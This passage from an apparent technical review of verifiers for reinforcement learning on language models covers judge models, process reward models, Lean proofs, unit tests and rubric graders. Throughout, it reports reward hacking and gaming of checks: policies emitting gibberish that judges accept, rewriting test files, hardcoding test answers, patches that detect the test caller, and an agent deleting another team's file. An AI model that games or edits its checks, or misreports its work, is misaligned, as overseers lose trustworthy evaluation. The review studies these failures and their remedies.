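Fine-tuning the judge on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. Training with the fine-tuned judge went normally for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy later fell steeply and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Even the best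 version of the policy from this run averaged only 55.6, so the judge was a worse reward after fine-tuning, even though it was more accurate.

Running the rule-based checker first did not prevent this, because Math-Verify rejects gibberish and every answer it rejects goes to the judge. The reward curve alone would not have exposed the problem either, since it looked like rapid progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot in general tell from the observations available during training which wrong answers a verifier accepts, so they need an outside check such as GPT-4o's grades.

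During training, the policy never exploited the judge that Huang and colleagues had not fine-tuned. But when they gave that judge meaningless symbols in place of answers, it accepted 23.6 per cent of them, compared with 29.5 per cent for the fine-tuned version. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this flaw.

Zhao and colleagues met the same problem when one of their training runs collapsed into outputs of fewer than 30 tokens that contained no solution. They tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, each either punctuation alone or a stock phrase that announces a solution. The table gives the average share of these responses that each judge accepted over five sets of questions.

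| Judge | Empty responses accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 |

Newer judges may well do better. Size was no protection, as the two Qwen models show.

Huang and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted meaningless symbols only 0.4 per cent of the time. Their prompt probably explains much of the difference, because for judges without special training it left out the question and told them to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model's false positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on grade-school problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH, so the rate depends on the prompt as well as the judge. Perhaps a large judge that is given the question solves it and compares the reference with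 its own solution instead of with the response.

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to resist these responses. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, accepted 0.1 and 0.8 per cent of the empty responses respectively, and still agreed with human graders about as often as GPT-4o did. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against these judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar defence that held up during training and prevented several collapses. But a fresh search found new triggers, which the hardened judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

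### What a second opinion gains and costs

Huang and colleagues' original judge raised the average score by 2.3 points. It also lengthened training by 25.7 per cent, because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

TinyV is also a 1.5-billion-parameter model that examines only answers the rules reject, but it outputs only "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues report that it lengthened training by only 6 per cent and raised the average score by 2.6 points for one policy and 2.8 for another. However, they trained on questions chosen because the rules had failed on them, and one of their four benchmarks consists of questions whose answers are hard to check. Without that benchmark, the average gains shrink to about 0.2 and 1.6 points. These smaller gains may understate the benefit, because a rule-based checker graded the other three benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers that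 the policy had learned to give by training with TinyV.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained judge models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the final answer in a model's full output and compare it with the reference. The training data were 19 language models' answers to 24 benchmarks, labelled by GPT-4o and human annotators. Every judge was right more than 95 per cent of the time on their tests. However, Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

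A better reason to use xVerify is that it is harder to fool. Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version to check answers after the rules, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training. They think xVerify's direct verdicts help, because a misleading answer then has no chain of reasoning to influence. This was one run of about 550 steps, only a hundred more than the other judge took to fail. Still, for developers who need a model to check answers, it seems best to apply rules first and then use a judge that gives a direct verdict. TinyV also works this way, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false positive rate is unreported.

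### Scores for single steps

A developer can reward sound reasoning as well as correct answers by scoring each step of a solution with a process reward model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two families of these models. Skywork's models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and the last step's score becomes the reward. Qwen's models look for the first mistake, and the reward is the lowest step score.

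Both models were good at ignoring style. Rewording or padding a solution usually changed the reward by less than 0.1. The models were less reliable on logic. When Tiwari and colleagues attached a solution to an unrelated question, Skywork's reward typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's often stayed high. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's model penalised some solutions heavily but missed many others.

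They then searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, with 1.5 billion parameters, such a string raised the average reward from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems not used in the search. The search was much less effective against the 7-billion-parameter version, and it failed entirely against Qwen's model, perhaps because raising one step's score lowered another's.

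Qwen's model resisted that search but still wasn't safe to train on. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition problems with only the step scores as reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and they attribute about 43 per cent of the rise to style. The policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning under Skywork's model and very little under Qwen's. Writing little makes sense when the worst step sets the reward, because each additional step could lower it.

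Such a small policy could probably solve few of these problems at the start, so this experiment is better evidence that the reward taught nothing useful than that it did harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a case of real loss, in which a policy trained on step scores fell from 71 to 31 per cent on grade-school problems. The researchers avoided this by using the step scores only when every output for a prompt had the wrong final answer. The answer checker therefore still decides the reward whenever it can distinguish between outputs.

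### Formal proof

Software can also check reasoning without a judging model. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, the policy writes a complete proof and a program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel would reject a proof that crossed out the sixes. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person or, often, another language model first has to translate the problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check the translation.

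*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found many faulty translations. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The rule that a − b + b = a therefore fails whenever b is larger than a, and no policy can prove it for all natural numbers. Other translations drop part of the task, such as one that kept an inequality but left out the request to determine when equality holds. Another translation contained contradictory assumptions, from which a policy can prove anything.

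In training, an unprovable statement wastes the prompt, because every output fails. A statement that is too weak does more damage, because the model can earn reward by proving something easier than the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of Aristotle, an AI system that solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

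Automated checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues raised 4,833 warnings in about 10,000 problems and proved that 398 of them were real defects. Neither number gives an error rate, because the audit included overlapping copies of the same collections and half of the proven defects were axioms in a single collection. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of 20 defective problems. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two, but repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores.

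The software around the kernel can fail as well. Until version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success even though the kernel had not properly checked a proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

Translating answers into a formal language can lose more precision than the proof checker's kernel adds. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a policy's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, with 84.5 per cent precision. Rule-based checkers remain the more precise reward when a reference answer is available, reaching 99 per cent. Formal proof is more useful when there is no reference answer, or when the developer wants the reasoning itself to be valid.

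## Unit tests as rewards for code

A test suite checks a program by running it, so two correct programs can earn the same reward even if their code is very different. This avoids most of the problems answer checkers have with notation. But a program can work on every tested input and fail on others, so test suites often accept incorrect programs.

### From test results to a reward

For a short exercise, the training software runs the policy's function on each test and records $t_i=1$ for a pass and $t_i=0$ for a failure. With $n$ tests, the two common rewards are

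$$r_{\text{all}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}t_i\qquad\qquad r_{\text{share}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}t_i$$

Unit tests can provide an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the program passes every test, or a reward that also gives partial credit. Partial credit helps when no attempt passes every test, but a policy can get stuck on programs that pass most of the tests.

Larger tasks come from public software projects. The makers of a training set take a bug report and the tests that the project's programmers added when they fixed the bug. The policy reads the bug report and the project's code, but not the tests, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual all-or-nothing reward, which the policy gets only if the patch passes the tests that the buggy code failed and doesn't break any that the buggy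 code passed. Before including a task, the makers normally check only that the buggy code fails the tests and the programmers' own fix passes them. This doesn't show that other correct patches would pass, or that wrong ones would fail.

The following function should return whether a year is a leap year. It is wrong, but it passes all three tests.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

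assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. The function passes the third test, on 2000, even though it doesn't implement this rule. It would fail a fourth test on 1900, which would lower the all-or-nothing reward to 0 but the share reward only to 0.75.

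Random tests are slow to find a rare bug. A program that is wrong on a share $q$ of inputs passes $n$ randomly chosen tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. The function above is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it would pass 100 random tests about 47 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the leap-year rule can expose the bug with one test. No finite suite can rule out every wrong program, because a program can store the tested answers and return anything elsewhere. For example, the one-line function `return year in (2000, 2024)` also passes the three tests.

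### How often test suites are wrong

Early evidence came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave it 80 times as many tests, which lowered the measured success rates of models at the time by up to 28.9 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also report that 11 per cent of the benchmark's reference solutions were wrong.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, and asked it for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan compared each passing patch with the correct one, mostly by running both on 6 to 12 inputs, and called a task hackable if they behaved differently. By this measure, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4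 per cent) were hackable. The first version of the audit reported 14 hackable tasks (28.6 per cent), but on three of them only the correct fix had passed. One passing patch checked whether a test function was calling it and changed its behaviour only then. Another applied security options only for the exact file names in the test.

The share of hackable tasks depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8 per cent, averaged over three runs. It was 32.0 per cent when Rajan withheld the correct patch, which a policy would not see in training. Some of the differences may also be harmless, since two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs that the issue never mentions. With the correct patch withheld and only inputs that the issue describes counted, 10.2 per cent of tasks were hackable.

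These figures describe what an attacker can find, but most policies start by trying to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined attempts from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, which had been kept because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4 per cent gave a different result from the correct fix on a case that the issue describes. A reviewing model classified most of these differences as harmless (a different ordering, for example) and 6.9 per cent of the 873 patches as wrong.

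Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built from GitHub projects. Of the distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model, 26.1 per cent were false positives. The two rates are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues counted patches that broke working behaviour, while Rajan looked for failures on the issue itself. Two of the SWE-Gym researchers rechecked 15 of the false positives by hand. One agreed with 10 of them and the other with 12, so some verdicts were probably too harsh. But the count leaves out patches that fix only part of the bug.

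Tests from real projects also reject many correct patches. Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55 per cent had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. They confirmed each case by writing such a fix and running the tests on it. The tests often require details that the issue doesn't mention, such as the name of an internal function. In one task, the issue called for a warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the original programmers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then reinforced the exact wording because it was the only difference between those four and the two that passed.

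Tests written by models often reject correct code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9 per cent of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct patch. One had a wrong import path, and another asserted the opposite of the function's documented behaviour. Gupta and Joshi conclude from such cases that which way a verifier errs depends on what it checks and who built it. A programmer's few examples tend to accept wrong programs, while tests based on a model's guesses about the required behaviour tend to reject correct ones.

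### An experiment with weak and strong tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how false positives affect a policy during training, which these rates don't measure. (This is not the Zhang who led the SWE-Gym audit.) The tasks came from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, for which EvalPlus had generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang trained one set of 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder policies with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, and kept everything else the same: 250 tasks, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

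The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on the extra tests. On 292 other tasks, which Zhang always scored with extra tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap of −0.42 to 0.74. Both sets of policies improved on the model they started from. The weak original tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming the policy, so this was not reward hacking in the narrow sense.

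A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones is not always wrong, because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang classified all 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward in the Qwen runs and found that 47.57 per cent contained real bugs. The others failed for reasons such as an invalid test input, a different output convention or a time limit. The share with real bugs was 45.37 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 62.78 per cent for the Llama model, although Zhang checked the Llama figure least thoroughly.

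Zhang could also predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, the share in this audit had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded in training. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two models. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest. A high correlation is expected when training changes the policy only slightly, because the audit and the training runs then measure nearly the same programs against the same tests. The audit is still useful because it takes little compute and lets developers fix the worst tasks first. About half of the false positives came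 from 18 of the 250 tasks.

The effect on ability was small even though the reward often favoured wrong programs. In about 12 per cent of the Qwen groups in which at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. Yet training did not make the policy better at finding holes in the tests, as false positives made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and on the task that most persistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 buggy programs were different. A scan for known tricks found none. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made rather than introducing new ones.

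This result may not generalise to large models. Training added only about two points to the policies' scores on the other tasks, and the data cannot exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain. The short exercises and small models may also have limited what a policy could discover. Zhang saw no growth in false positives from longer training alone (800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models), although a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

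Zhang scored the results with the same kind of tests that had supplied the rewards for the other policies. If this favoured either side, it should have favoured those policies, which makes the null result a little stronger.

### Policies that defeat the test process

A policy that can edit files may find a way to pass the tests without writing a working program. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies this with a small task in which the policy has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression equal to a target. The policy writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The policy can edit both, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier or rewrite the test to accept anything. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after any edits. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem and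 provides the ground truth reward.

Khalifa and colleagues count any output that passes the edited test but fails the original problem as "reward hacking". They trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to reward hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, despite having the same loophole.

The result changed when the models first imitated examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues had kept only examples that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2 per cent of the 15,599 remaining examples were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes edited the files when it couldn't find a solution. After this stage the models still almost never cheated, but during the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B came to cheat in 96 per cent of its outputs. Qwen3-8B changed in a similar way, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly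 cheated. As cheating spread, some policies stopped giving correct solutions they could find before.

The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems, where the policy saw up to three of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent before this training to 38 per cent after it. The policy cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests into its code, a different trick from the one it had learned in training.

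Models in public use cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating here covers more than beating a test. In one run, an agent freeing up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The rates don't show which rewards, if any, taught the behaviour.

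How often a model cheats also depends on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the agents had no other agents' work to look at, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated.

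### Accidental passes and learned ones

Zhang's policies and those of Khalifa and colleagues both earned rewards for wrong programs, but only Khalifa and colleagues' policies learned to produce more of them. One likely reason is that treating every fourth year as a leap year earns a reward on only one task, whereas rewriting the test file earns one on every task, so each prompt on which the policy does it reinforces the same behaviour. A policy can exploit a false positive when it can learn to produce some feature that triggers it. The 55 buggy programs in Zhang's largest case seem to have shared no such feature beyond the mistake itself.

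The policy also has to produce the trick occasionally before training can reinforce it. This would explain why six of the eight models never learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, and why so few examples were enough to get some of them to start cheating. The clearest sign of an exploitable error is therefore a false positive rate that rises during training, since false positives from an accidental weakness stay at about the rate of the untrained model.

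Cheating is harder to identify in a single program, because code that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake, as Khalifa and colleagues point out. They counted a HumanEval solution as cheating only if a monitoring model found copied test values or a fixed return value used to pass the visible tests. The monitor's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

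Data that developers select with weak tests can contain both kinds of pass. Rajan describes four wrong patches from SWE-agent-LM's training data. Two look like ordinary mistakes. Of the other two, one skipped the exact path that the test checked, and one recognised the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Given the *Countdown-Code* result, even a few such examples are concerning, because later reinforcement learning could amplify them.

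### Repairing tests and graders

Tampering is easier to fix than a weak test, because software can detect an edited file without access to the right answer. Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated most.

- Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The policy ended up solving about 78 per cent of problems, the best result of any remedy. Finding the cheats requires a correct check of every example, but only once.
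- Reducing the reward for detected tampering brought cheating below 20 per cent, and the policy kept improving at the real task. With larger penalties, it also cheated less on HumanEval, where the rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent.
- An instruction not to modify the tests suppressed cheating as well, but the policy's real performance suffered. With the stricter wording it fell to zero.

Developers can also move the checker out of the policy's reach. Rajan cites a project that ran the checker in an isolated environment while one model attacked it and another repaired it. This lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate when attacking Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent.

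To repair a weak test, someone has to know what the program should do. Rajan runs each new test on a correct patch and a wrong one, and accepts it only if the correct patch passes and the wrong patch fails. Asking a model to judge the tests instead is unreliable. In one run without these checks, a judging model reported that new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. With the checks, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM's training data. Even after engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Rajan's attacker found hackable tests in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

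Better tests have so far improved the accuracy of the reward more than they have improved the policy. In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests removed the inflated reward but did not measurably change the policy's ability. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a larger policy, Qwen3.5-9B, on SWE-Gym. They also tested the effect of dealing with tests that reject correct patches, mostly by replacing the affected tasks. They trained on sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds each, and measured the share of new tasks that the policy solved.

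| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited for rejected correct patches | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests against wrong patches | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Policies trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than policies trained on the original tasks. With three seeds, the scores of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when Zhang and colleagues averaged the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks.

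Dropping the tasks that the policy never solves, a common filter that takes much less work, gave no such improvement. Of the never-solved tasks in the original set, 74 per cent had a test that rejected correct patches, so the filter does remove many faulty tests. But the policy learns almost nothing from those tasks under GRPO, since nearly all attempts score zero. The faulty tests that mislead the policy are in tasks it sometimes solves, all of which the filter keeps.

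The added tests against wrong patches covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample. They lowered the training reward on those tasks by about 13 points. The reward fell by nearly as much when Zhang and colleagues applied the same tests to patches from policies trained without them, so the policy trained with them had barely adapted. The benchmarks could also have missed an improvement, since some wrong patches pass their tests. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, Arctic-SWE, that did report better policies after strengthening the tests. Its team worked on 4,889 tasks whose tests they had found too loose, many more than the 143 here, but ran each comparison only once.

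## Rule checks, checklists and rubrics for following instructions

Rule checks cover only the conditions that a program can test, such as a word limit. Checklists add yes-or-no questions drawn from the instruction, and a judging model answers most of them. Rubrics list what a good answer should contain, including facts that the user never mentioned. Proxies that cover more also depend more on a judging model.

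### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, has 25 constraint templates, such as a maximum number of sentences, and checks each with a short Python function. Developers began generating training data from the same templates, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 new constraints to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general. One requires two declarative sentences for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

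Pyatkin and colleagues then used such checks as a reward. They wrote 29 more constraints for training, combined them with IFEval's, and attached several to each prompt. The reward is a weighted sum over the constraints the output meets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, with GRPO and also scored it on AlpacaEval, where a judging model compares its answers to ordinary requests with another model's.

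| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on constraints alone generalized to constraints that weren't in the training data, but it made the policy worse at ordinary requests. One prompt contained a problem about a flower shop's profits and a list of words to include. The policy repeatedly wrote the required words in bold and did not try to solve the problem.

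The reward in the last row also uses a reward model. An output that meets some of its constraints gains 1 if the reward model scores it above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. The trade-off may be smaller than this, because the run lasted 1,100 steps and a typical run took 2,000.

Rewarding each constraint separately gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues found that this can hurt when partly correct outputs are much more likely than fully correct ones.

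Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, combined code checks with a judging model and then removed each in turn. The policy trained with both scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the code checks and 74.7 without the judge. On CFBench, another test of constraints, removing the code checks barely changed the score, from 72 to 73, but removing the judge lowered it to 59.

### Checklists drawn from the instruction

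Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote a separate checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. They scored an answer as follows:

1. Four small models answer the instruction, some well and some badly. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail. It turns these into yes-or-no questions and gives each a weight from 0 to 100.
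2. The larger model scores the policy's answer on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise.
3. If a program can settle the question exactly, the larger model writes one. The program returns 0 or 100, and the question's score becomes the average of this number and the judge's score.
4. The answer's total is the weighted average over all the questions.

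For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the checklist's two questions were whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking. They added a question with full weight to every checklist about whether the answer addresses the request directly, stays on topic, and has a suitable tone.

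They sampled two answers per instruction, kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on some question, and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Because they did this instead of using a policy gradient method, the policy could not search for new ways to raise the judge's scores as training went on, and the results may not carry over to GRPO.

The table compares policies trained on preferences from different sources, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are specialised reward models.

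| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

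The checklist produced the best policy on the first three benchmarks, which test whether answers meet detailed conditions. But the checklist was much less accurate than Skywork on RewardBench. It scored 88.5 per cent on reasoning and 71.4 per cent on safety, while Skywork scored 98.1 and 93.0.

Part of the explanation is that RewardBench also measures safety, which a checklist drawn from an instruction has little to do with. Viswanathan and colleagues don't offer checklists as a substitute for safety training. The policy trained with Skywork did better than the one trained with checklists on both benchmarks of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The accuracy figures also come from simpler checklists, which the larger model wrote from the instruction alone, without seeing other models' answers. A policy that Viswanathan and colleagues trained on checklists of this kind scored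 only 69.5 on IFEval and 72.8 on FollowBench.

The checklist also seems to have made the scores more useful for training. For the Spanish translation, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct answer and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, the same judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork had the opposite problem, giving very different scores to answers that were about equally good. It scored two acceptable sentences containing the word "dense" at 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on such large gaps teaches a preference unrelated to the instruction.

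### Rubrics scored by a judging model

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. The model labels each criterion, and the label sets its weight $w_j$: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A judging model then decides whether the output meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is

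$$r_P(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. A short rubric might have these three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol, with a dose limit | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests rest and water | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
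| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The weights add up to 2, so both answers earn 0.5. Answer B makes up for the missing warning with two less important suggestions, and GRPO would reinforce both answers equally.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which trained the best policies overall. In one comparison on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained this way scored 35.9 per cent. The score was 32.0 when the model that wrote the rubrics had no reference answers, and 23.9 when the judge had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main results, so some of the gains may reflect what that model tends to rate highly. The policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where this is much less of a concern.

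Rubric rewards can be wrong because of the judge or the rubric. If answer B ended by telling the user to ask a pharmacist before taking anything new, a careless judge might count that as the warning about ibuprofen and raise the reward to 1, which would be a judge error. If another answer met all three criteria but also told the user to skip tonight's warfarin, even a perfect judge would give it the full reward. That would be a rubric error, because no criterion covers that advice.

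### When the judge misreads a criterion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two errors separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, graded the same outputs on the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with this panel on 17 per cent of medical criteria and the strong judge on 8 per cent.

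Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had started to credit that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The share also rose by about 25 percentage points in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained under the weak judge.

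The share can rise even if the policy isn't learning to fool the judge, because chance errors make up more of the new credits once real improvement runs out. But chance errors would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept rising steeply after the panel's had levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas under the strong judge it kept almost all of its gain to the end.

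The judges' mistakes, more than 53,000 in all, were of three kinds in roughly equal numbers:

- The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the output met only some of them.
- It credited a claim that the output implied but never made.
- It accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of mistake were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which a judge credits a generic statement as if it gave the required information.

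*Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that combining several judges does not remove the biases they share, which is also true of human raters. Discarding outputs on which the judges disagree can also discard cases where one judge correctly spotted a danger the others missed. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes, so Mahmoud and colleagues' panel also calls for some caution.

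A cheaper defence is to vary the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored each group of outputs on a random subset of its rubric, redrawn at every step, so that no single criterion counted every time. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked its answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

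### Which biases a policy finds

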